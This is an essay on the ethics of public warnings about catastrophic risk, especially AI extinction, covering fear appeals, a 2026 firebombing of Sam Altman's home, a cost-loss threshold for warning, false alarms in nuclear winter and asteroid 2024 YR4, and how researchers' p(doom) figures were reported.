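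It is also harder to be honest about efficacy. A doctor can say how well a vaccine protects people, but nobody knows how much a thousand calls to legislators reduce the chance of extinction. Campaigners may be tempted to exaggerate what a petition can achieve. They could instead make a smaller promise, such as that an official will record the call or that the bill would require a particular test. Most signatories of the 2023 pause letter who gave interviews had similarly modest hopes.

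People sometimes act without much hope. After watching *The Day After*, viewers felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war but more inclined to try. Witte's model does not easily explain this, though anger or a sense of duty might.

### What fear does to the people who feel it

Young people feared nuclear war, and then climate change, long before AI became a common worry. A Finnish study followed secondary school students for about five years from 1991, and those who had often feared nuclear war had about twice the odds of a common mental disorder at the end. The fear may have contributed, but teenagers who were already anxious may also have been more likely both to fear nuclear war and to develop a disorder later.

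In a 2021 study in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59 per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 per cent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Distress was associated with the belief that governments were failing to respond. A single survey can't show how much of the distress came from warnings and how much from the storms, fires and political failures they describe.

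In a five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, 60 per cent of students feared that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57 per cent felt daunted by the future. These figures concern the future in general, so they are weak evidence about fear of extinction, and they do not measure illness. But they suggest that talking about jobs instead of extinction, as the researchers recommend, would still distress people.

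Most people can probably hear a frightening warning without lasting harm, as the low number of calls to telephone lines after the television film *The Day After* suggests. But a few stop sleeping or give up their plans, and people who are already anxious or unwell may be at greater risk.

Adults generally have a right to know about a serious danger, and some fear is a reasonable response to one, so distress alone does not justify silence. But people who can do nothing with a warning suffer the distress and gain little from it. Researchers therefore have an ethical as well as a practical reason to say what can be done, and to direct their most frightening material at people with the power to act. They should be especially careful with children, who have the least power to act.

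### The attack at Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026 and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, they allege, he went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt at either place, according to *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Newsmax.

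FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports, citing the federal complaint, that police recovered kerosene, lighters and a document in which the suspect set out his opposition to AI and threatened Altman. Prosecutors say that the document also contained names and addresses of AI executives, and that he wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example".

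The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry penalties of 19 years to life in prison (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes homemade firebombs.

His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best" and blamed a mental health crisis. Courthouse News reported that she told a court he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court heard in July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment in place of prosecution.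 The defence was not seeking diversion at that point, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

The campaign group PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the organisation. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted roughly 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, although one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Ward said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack. The writings that prosecutors describe connect his alleged motive to fear of extinction, but they don't show which warning, if any, led him to violence, or whether he would have attacked someone without it.

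### Are those who warn responsible for violence they condemn?

The case for holding speakers responsible for violence by their listeners is that the violence is foreseeable. A warning that reaches millions of people will reach some who are unstable, and others who reason consistently from what it says. Most people accept that force can be justified to stop a killer. If a speaker says that a few named executives are about to kill everyone and that no lawful method can stop them, a listener may decide that an attack would be self-defence. The speaker has supplied most of the argument for the attack, and condemning violence afterwards does not retract those claims.

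The case against blaming the speaker is that the same reasoning would condemn many warnings that people ought to give. Someone could commit violence after hearing a true report that a factory is poisoning a town or that a government is planning a massacre. If one listener's crime made the speaker guilty, no one could safely warn the public about a grave danger with a human cause. The attacker also makes his own decision. If he is psychotic, he may be less to blame for it, but that doesn't shift the blame to the speaker, because a delusion can form around almost any frightening idea. Altman, the target of the attack, signed the 2023 extinction statement himself, so a rule that blamed everyone who spread the warning would also blame him.

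Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US government can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, so a person can speak recklessly without breaking the law.

The arguments against holding speakers responsible are stronger for the warning itself than for how it is delivered. To explain the danger, researchers have to say that companies may build something lethal, but they don't have to publish home addresses, call executives murderers or claim that every peaceful option has failed. They can also say, before anyone is attacked, that violence is wrong and would not work, since other people would continue the research and the public would have good reason to turn against the attacker's cause. Speakers who ignore these precautions deserve some blame even if nobody is hurt, but those who take them do not become guilty because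 a listener commits a crime. Altman made a similar distinction in a blog post after the attack, writing that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

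## When is alarm warranted, and when is caution the error?

Researchers have to decide whether a danger deserves a public warning and how much doubt to admit. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this difficulty to *Discover* magazine in 1989. He said that he and his colleagues had promised, as scientists, to tell the whole truth with every caveat, but that they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which took public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make "simplified, dramatic statements" with little mention of doubts. He thought no formula could resolve this "double ethical bind" and each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", adding, "I hope that means being both."

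Critics often quoted the passage without its last line. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in APS News, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, by attributing to Schneider a statement he had never made, that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor of the mistake only after the issue was in print. Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* calls it a "gross misquotation" and reports Schneider's claim that his actual words were a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media. In his reply to Simon, Schneider said he had been deploring soundbite journalism, which leaves no time for all the caveats or all the plausible threats.

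Schneider was right to object, but even the full passage is easy to misread. He says scientists "have to" play down their doubts, and only the hope he expresses at the end qualifies this. His later advice is clearer. He wanted scientists to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up their short statements with articles and books for anyone who wants the details. He also wanted them to say which probabilities are objective and which are subjective, and to make clear that what to do about a risk is a choice about values. This is good advice on how to warn, but it leaves open how likely a danger must be before a warning is justified.

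### Scientists who understated the danger

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues found in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists had more often understated climate change than exaggerated it, although Schneider's critics assumed that scientists who want attention will exaggerate. They reviewed studies that compared the forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with what later happened. In 2001 the panel expected the sea to rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperatures were in the upper part of the forecast range. The main exception was the panel's first report, which predicted more warming than occurred.

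The panel's 2007 report shows how an underestimate can happen. The panel knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than its models could explain. It had no agreed way to forecast this, so it left out any further acceleration and projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

Brysse and colleagues attribute scientists' tendency toward "erring on the side of least drama" mainly to the culture of science. Scientists value restraint and detachment, so they demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a dull one. Geologists, for example, long resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry was pressuring them to.

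Outside critics also push scientists toward caution. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised not to issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". In 2011 an ozone hole did open over the Arctic, comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

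The evidence for this bias is suggestive but limited. The studies overlap and cover short periods, and Brysse and colleagues concede that they examine a small share of climate projections. A reviewer quoted in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* says climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Both claims may be true, since consistent forecasts can still run a little low.

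We can't assume that researchers who study extinction also understate the risk. IPCC authors have to agree on a text in large groups, where Brysse and colleagues suspect the bias toward understatement is stronger. Existential-risk researchers mostly publish alone or in small teams, and many chose the field because they were already worried.

Statisticians distinguish between a Type 1 error, seeing an effect that isn't there, and a Type 2 error, missing one that is. In public warnings, these are false alarms and missed warnings. By convention, scientists guard mainly against the first. That makes sense for a journal, because someone else can find a missed effect later, but it is a poor guide to warnings, where one mistake may do far more harm than the other.

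### How likely does the danger have to be?

Suppose a harm will occur with probability *p* unless people act. If they act on a true warning they save *B*, after paying for the precautions. If they act on a false alarm they lose *C*. Compared with silence, a warning is worth on average

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the rule is to warn when

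*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If evacuating a town before a flood saves 99 million pounds and an unnecessary evacuation costs 1 million, evacuating is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of flooding is above 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, the average gain is 0.02 × 99 million minus 0.98 × 1 million, or 1 million pounds, even though 98 of every 100 such evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary. Anyone who judges the officials by how often the flood arrives will think them incompetent, although they are making the right decision every time. Meteorologists have long used a similar rule, the cost-loss model, to decide when a forecast should trigger precautions.

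The rule also eases Schneider's bind. If a 1 per cent chance of disaster is enough to justify preparing, a scientist can ask people to prepare while saying that the disaster probably won't happen. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* similarly argues that uncertainty about the effects of three or four degrees of warming is itself a reason to cut emissions, so nobody has to overstate what they know. Part of the bind remains, because saying that disaster is unlikely may still get less coverage than predicting it.

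For AI, nobody can put numbers into the formula with confidence. *B* is large only if the warning reaches someone who can prevent the harm. *C* includes any medicines and other benefits that a needless slowdown would delay, and the distress of people frightened for nothing. Two people could agree that the probability of harm is 5 per cent and still disagree about warning the public. Someone who puts *B* at 99 and *C* at 1 would warn at any probability above 1 per cent, while someone who puts *B* at 80 and *C* at 20 would need a probability above 20 per cent.

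### What a false alarm costs the next warning

The simple rule ignores the effect of a false alarm on later warnings, which are weaker if people learn to ignore the speaker. If each false alarm cuts the response to the next warning by 10 per cent, then after ten false alarms the response is about 35 per cent of what it was (0.9^10).

*C* should include this loss. Suppose the speaker is certain to need one more warning later, also worth 99. If a false alarm today would reduce the later warning's value by 9.9, *C* rises from 1 to 10.9 and the threshold from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. If there is only a one in ten chance that the later warning will be needed, the threshold is about 2 per cent. An agency that issues warnings every week should therefore require a higher probability before warning than a scientist who expects to give one warning in a lifetime.

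The 10 per cent is an assumption, and studies of false alarms have had mixed results. In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. They reacted with less fear to the next threat. Dow and Cutter (1998) questioned residents of the Carolinas about two hurricanes in 1996. Many had evacuated for the first, which came ashore elsewhere, but the false alarm had little influence on whether they left for the second.

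Simmons and Sutter (2009) found a larger effect in American tornadoes. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of false warnings went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. They controlled for other differences between places, but they inferred from the casualties that people had ignored the warnings, without observing it directly.

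LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment in which people used forecasts to decide whether to salt roads against ice. Participants trusted advice less when it produced many false alarms, but modestly reducing false alarms did little to improve their decisions. Giving them the probability of freezing helped more. This is encouraging for anyone who warns about unlikely events, but the participants learned from dozens of forecasts whether the advice was good, and people can't learn that way about warnings of extinction.

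An honest, accurate forecaster can also seem to have raised false alarms. Suppose someone warns of ten independent dangers and correctly gives each a 5 per cent chance of occurring. There is about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) that none occurs, which would leave only 35 per cent of the original response.

Ten quiet outcomes are some evidence against the forecaster, because a fantasist whose dangers are all imaginary would produce them every time. A listener who at first thought the forecaster equally likely to be honest or a fantasist should lower the chance of honesty from 50 to about 37 per cent, which is a reason for mild doubt. If the forecaster had put each danger at 50 per cent, ten quiet outcomes would have had a chance of only one in 1,024 if the forecasts were right, and the listener could safely stop listening. The calculation requires the dangers to be independent. Ten annual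 warnings about the same machine probably rest on the same assumptions, and all of them may be wrong for the same reason.

Critics of AI warnings drew too strong a conclusion from a single disappointment in 2025. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that many people expected OpenAI's GPT-5 to be a big step towards machines that can do whatever people can, and that it let many of them down. David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, declared, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Stuart Russell replied that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that the prospect of such machines would deserve a lot of work even if they were 30 years away.

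One weak product is little evidence about a danger that might be decades off, so Russell and Toner have the stronger argument. But their defence covers only warnings that gave no early date, and readers of *AI 2027* could reasonably remember it as giving one. A warning without any date is also flawed, because no uneventful year counts as evidence against it. Researchers who want credit for careful forecasts should say in advance what would make them less worried.

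### If the stakes are unlimited

Sandberg's rule for checking strange claims gave no clear point at which to stop checking when human extinction was at stake, and the warning rule has the same weakness. If future generations count, *B* may be extremely large, and as *B* grows, *C* / (*B* + *C*) shrinks towards zero. Even a tiny probability then justifies a warning, and critics object that this would lead to permanent alarm about everything, including Sandberg's summoned demons. Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead offers his victim a vast reward for handing over a wallet. However much the victim doubts him, the mugger can offset the doubt by promising a larger reward.

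One reply is that a warning can also do unlimited harm. It might prompt governments to race for a dangerous technology, as *Nature*'s editors feared, or to seize powers that they never give up. If a warning lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points in one way but raises it by 0.2 in another, the speaker should keep quiet whether the future is worth a billion lives or a trillion, because the same number multiplies both the benefit and the harm. Vast stakes make it more important to judge correctly whether to warn, but they do not always favour alarm.

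Another reply is that the formula compares a warning with silence, while in practice warnings compete with one another. If ten dangers all have unlimited stakes, we can't use the stakes to choose which one to put on the front page. The choice should depend on how likely each danger is and how much publicity would reduce it. Danger from demons is unlikely, and publicity would do little to reduce it.

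Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level. This prevents Pascal's mugging, but any cut-off is arbitrary and people can manipulate it. A danger with a one in a thousand chance might come about in a thousand ways, each with a one in a million chance. Someone who dismissed each of these would dismiss the whole danger.

The rule is more useful when applied separately to each possible response. A research grant wastes little money if the danger is imaginary, so a small probability can justify it. Closing an industry is far more expensive, so it requires a much higher probability, at least if a cheaper measure would prevent most of the harm. The rule rarely justifies a permanent state of emergency.

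Many people who warn about AI can justify doing so without assuming that the stakes are unlimited. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent and accepts the 1 per cent threshold would conclude that a warning is justified even if they ignored future generations. The disagreement is then about whether the 5 per cent estimate is right.

### When "if" turns into "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) accused ethicists of skipping that question. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, which some people expected to abolish ageing or connect brains to machines. He noticed a recurring kind of sentence that begins with something that might become possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. This makes the improbable future seem inevitable.

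For example, it is reasonable to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder. Nordmann found the same pattern in proposals to rewrite criminal law to hold machines responsible. He considered ethical concern "a scarce resource" that people shouldn't waste on incredible futures while real technologies needed their attention.

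In terms of the warning rule, such sentences go from *B* to a demand for action without estimating *p*. Some AI warnings do this. For example, a speaker may describe in detail what a superintelligence could do to humanity, then ask for new laws without giving any reason to expect that such a system will exist.

Nordmann objected to only some kinds of talk about the future. In a footnote, he accepted the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues as a different kind of conditional, because it leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it. AI researchers can meet the same standard by showing how today's systems behave in tests, or what companies are spending on their successors. Nordmann would still want to know why a trend should continue. He criticised charts that extended Moore's law, the steady improvement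 in computer chips, to all technology.

His argument is less convincing about when ethicists should begin. He describes a patient approach in which they wait for a real problem to appear, as they did with the toxicity of very small particles. Waiting works when early harm is limited and reveals the danger in time to protect everyone else, but extinction, as Yampolskiy points out, would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

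### Nuclear winter, 1983

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that the fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. Five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, then calculated that in a war involving several thousand megatons of explosives, this could cause temperatures on land to fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons, a small part of the arsenals of the time, might cause a severe chill if the bombs fell on cities.

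About a hundred scientists reviewed the work privately in April 1983. On 30 October, Sagan, whom millions knew from television, described it in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine. A public conference in Washington opened the next day. The paper did not appear in *Science* until 23 December, so for almost eight weeks most scientists could not examine the full calculations behind a conclusion the public had already heard. In a companion paper, biologists wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

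The first estimates overstated the cooling. The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above dry land, without winds, seasons or the warmth of the oceans. The five scientists acknowledged that the oceans would reduce the cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who would describe the double ethical bind three years later, reported in *Foreign Affairs* that three-dimensional models gave much milder results. They considered a global apocalypse extremely improbable, though they still expected serious damage. In 1990 the original five revised their estimate to an average summer temperature drop of 10 to 20 °C on land in northern mid-latitudes, with worse cold in places.

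Later studies of nuclear winter have moved the estimates in both directions. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found with a modern climate model that the smoke could stay up for about ten years, much longer than the early studies had assumed. They concluded that a large nuclear war would still be catastrophic. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to affect the climate much. Researchers still disagree about how much of a city would burn and how far the smoke would rise.

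Under the warning rule, the scientists were right to speak out in 1983. Famine across the northern hemisphere was a real possibility if war came, and there were other good arguments for their main request, fewer weapons. Acting on a false alarm could still have done harm, because deep cuts might have made war more likely, as supporters of nuclear deterrence believed. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act, although a statesman's recollection is weak evidence of his motives at the time.

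Publishing the magazine article eight weeks before the journal paper is harder to defend. Arms policy takes years to change, so waiting for the journal, or releasing the full calculations with the article, would have lost little. Either choice would also have made the work harder to dismiss as publicity.

Sagan's next warning damaged his credibility more. In January 1991 he said that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might disrupt harvests across South Asia. The wells burned for months. The sky over the Persian Gulf went dark and temperatures there fell, but little smoke reached the upper atmosphere and Asia was spared. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes. Opponents also used it to argue against nuclear winter, though oil wells burning in a desert are a poor test of what burning cities would do.

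### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers agreed on how to warn about asteroids long before they needed to. The Torino scale rates an asteroid from 0 (no hazard) to 10, based on its size and its chance of hitting the Earth. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), the great majority of the objects that monitoring centres track never rise above 0. A rating of 3 means at least a 1 per cent chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. According to the official description, the public should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away, but new observations will most likely bring the rating back to 0.

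On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, gives its size as about 60 metres across. The object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, injuring more than 1,500 people, was about 20 metres across. 2024 YR4 could have devastated a city, but it was never an existential risk.

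| Date | Estimated chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 29 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

On 27 January 2025, all three centres that calculate impact odds put the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth above 1 per cent. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which coordinates observatories, issued its first official notice of a possible impact. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent, the highest it had recorded for an object of this size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The European Space Agency (ESA) put the peak at 2.8 per cent in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*.

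The odds rose and then collapsed for a geometrical reason. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1.3 per cent of the line. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3.2 per cent, although the asteroid's real course hasn't changed. Once the line is so short that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls almost to zero.

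The agencies explained this before it happened. ESA (2025) wrote on 29 January that an asteroid's impact probability often rises at first and then quickly drops to zero. IAWN (2025) forecast in a presentation on 4 February that the probability would probably fall below 0.1 per cent, but gave a worst case of more than 20 per cent. IAWN also told United Nations delegates, when the risk stood at 1.9 per cent, that the asteroid had "about a 98% chance of missing Earth".

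A full moon prolonged the uncertainty by stopping new observations for about a week in February, and by the time the sky was dark again the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes could follow it (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, 2026). Observations from those telescopes ruled out the threat within days, and IAWN withdrew its warning on 24 February in its *Final Notification* (2025). Observations with the Webb space telescope later ruled out a remaining 4 per cent chance of a collision with the Moon (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*).

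No impact was coming, but the warning was still justified because a small chance of losing a city was worth some telescope time, which was most of what the network needed at that point. The burden fell mainly on the specialists. Kathryn Kumamoto, who works in planetary defence, said in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* that it "easily overwhelmed everything else that we were doing". Better equipment might have prevented much of the alarm. Borzych reports a radar specialist's view that if the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico had still been working, its observations would probably have taken the asteroid off the risk list early on.

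Planetary defence also shows that the threshold for alarm can fall as the stakes rise without reaching zero. Richard Binzel, who created the Torino scale, told Smithsonian magazine that an object less than about 100 metres across counts as no hazard if its chance of impact is below one in a thousand. For larger objects the chance must be lower still, and in 2025 an object about 100 metres across reached level 1 with odds of only 1 in 8,300. When the odds for 2024 YR4 had dropped to 1 in 20,000, Binzel announced, "That's impact probability zero folks!" The probability was not literally zero, but it was within the range that the scale had already defined as no hazard.

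Researchers who warn about AI have no such scale and could not simply copy this one. Three centres independently calculated the asteroid's odds of impact from shared measurements and got similar answers, and everyone knew that a few more weeks of observations would probably settle the matter. Superintelligence has no agreed calculation to repeat and no observation that both sides expect to settle the question. Researchers could still copy the practice of stating beforehand which findings would raise the alarm and which would end it.

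## How should a chance of extinction be stated in public?

Many researchers state the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, though there is no agreed way to calculate it. One of those percentages became world news in September 2026. Speakers can show how worried they are more precisely with a number than with a word like "serious". But to use the number, the public also needs to know what might happen, by when, what the speaker assumes companies and governments will do, where the figure comes from and who disagrees.

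### Two posts on X

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had helped train language models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints much of the thread. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", but he gave no probability. He also said that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and admit their fear in private.

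Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In a follow-up, he said the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying "Right now there's no risk of extinction," according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Their colleague Samuel Marks, also posting on X and writing in a personal capacity, said developers believed that AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years.

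The posts were viewed much more than earlier ones like them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts more than 100 million views of Coxon's post within days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Hubinger's reply passed 10 million, according to a BBC figure repeated in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. A view on X means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen. The post in Coxon's thread with the sentence about killing us all had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. The largest figures therefore overstate how many people saw the warning in his own words.

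### Shorthand or alarm?

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributes the uproar to a difference in how AI labs and the public understand such estimates. In a lab, a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but the public compares it with the risks they accept from planes and medicines. Nobody would board an aircraft whose maker gave it a one in ten chance of crashing. The writer Cal Newport went further, claiming in the headline of his response that Anthropic had just threatened to kill billions of people.

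The explanation is partly right, since someone with no idea whether a thing will happen may still avoid saying zero, and 10 per cent is a convenient round number for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". But Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" in the danger, which suggests that he meant the figure literally. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that number absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. These researchers seem to be as alarmed by the figure as the public was. If a speaker means "I have no idea", those words would be clearer than a percentage.

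The deadline and source given for the 10 per cent estimate also changed as people repeated it, though the number did not. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave the deadline as "this decade" in the summary and "within the next decade" in the article. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then gave his deadline as 2030, about six years too early. A summary in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributed his personal estimate to Anthropic, a mistake that Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* specifically warned against. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* credited the 10 per cent to Coxon rather than Hubinger.

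### What p(doom) leaves out

People in the field call such a figure their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It usually means the speaker's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but speakers differ about what they include. L'Express, citing the New York Times, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and says Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularized it.

Hubinger wrote about AI killing all humans. Others' definitions of doom also include the collapse of civilisation, or disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats these as separate outcomes, because a small group of survivors is enough to rule out extinction, and people could lose their influence gradually without a disaster. It adds that a claim of permanence needs separate evidence from a claim of severity. Two people who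 agree about the future could therefore put p(doom) at 3 and 30 per cent respectively, if only the second counts disempowerment.

Many estimates have no date, and few mention what governments are expected to do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several researchers' estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50 per cent, but the statement cited gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave no number.

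| Who | Chance | Outcome | Period | Assumed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | not stated |
| Williams | 70% | extinction | three years | no regulation or slowdown |
| Irving | about 50% | extinction | not stated | not stated |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | not stated |
| Christiano | "meaningful risk" | irreversible loss of control | "very near term" | not stated |

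Nobody can rank these five people by how worried they are. Williams may be no gloomier than Hubinger if he expects governments to act. A forecaster may give a low figure because they expect the public to demand strict rules. If the forecaster leaves that condition unstated, a legislator who reads the figure as permission to do nothing removes the reason it was low. Even Hubinger's ">10%" is only a lower limit, so someone who believed the chance was 90 per cent could truthfully endorse it.

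Public statements of the chance of extinction usually omit the basis for the number too. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. But according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, he told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In a BBC interview that week, he said that 10 per cent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and also that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). These remarks are consistent, since a guess can be reasonable, but a headline rarely has room for both the estimate and the caveat.

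### Turning ten years into one

A 10 per cent risk over ten years is slightly more than 1 per cent a year. If the chance of surviving each year is *s*, the chance of surviving all ten is *s*^10. Setting that equal to 0.9 gives *s* = 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05 per cent. If the deadline were the end of 2030, as some readers came to believe, the same 10 per cent would mean about 2.4 per cent a year. Williams's 70 per cent over three years means 33 per cent a year.

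The yearly figure makes the periods comparable, but it assumes that the risk is constant, which Hubinger evidently does not believe, since he thinks present models pose little danger. If the risk were zero for the first five years and constant for the next five, it would be about 2.1 per cent a year in the later period. Someone who used the 1 per cent average to judge the coming year's risk would then overestimate it, and might become less concerned when the risk was about to rise.

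Combining several people's estimates is also difficult, because the result depends on the method. Suppose nine people say 5 per cent and one says 95 per cent. The median, the middle answer, is 5 per cent. The mean is (9 × 5 + 95) / 10, or 14 per cent. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives about 9 per cent. All three calculations are correct, so a campaigner or a sceptic can choose whichever figure suits their case. A reader would learn more from seeing all ten estimates.

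### What AI researchers said in the surveys

The most widely quoted group estimates come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. As in the example of the ten people, a minority with high estimates pulled the mean far above the median. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of the answers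 ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

Many headlines reduced this to a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes. That leaves out disempowerment, which the question included, and makes the median answer sound like a consensus. The wording of the question also affected the answers. Other participants were asked about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This version covers fewer possible causes, so the probability should be lower, but the median was 10 per cent, twice as high. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to picture, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman tested.

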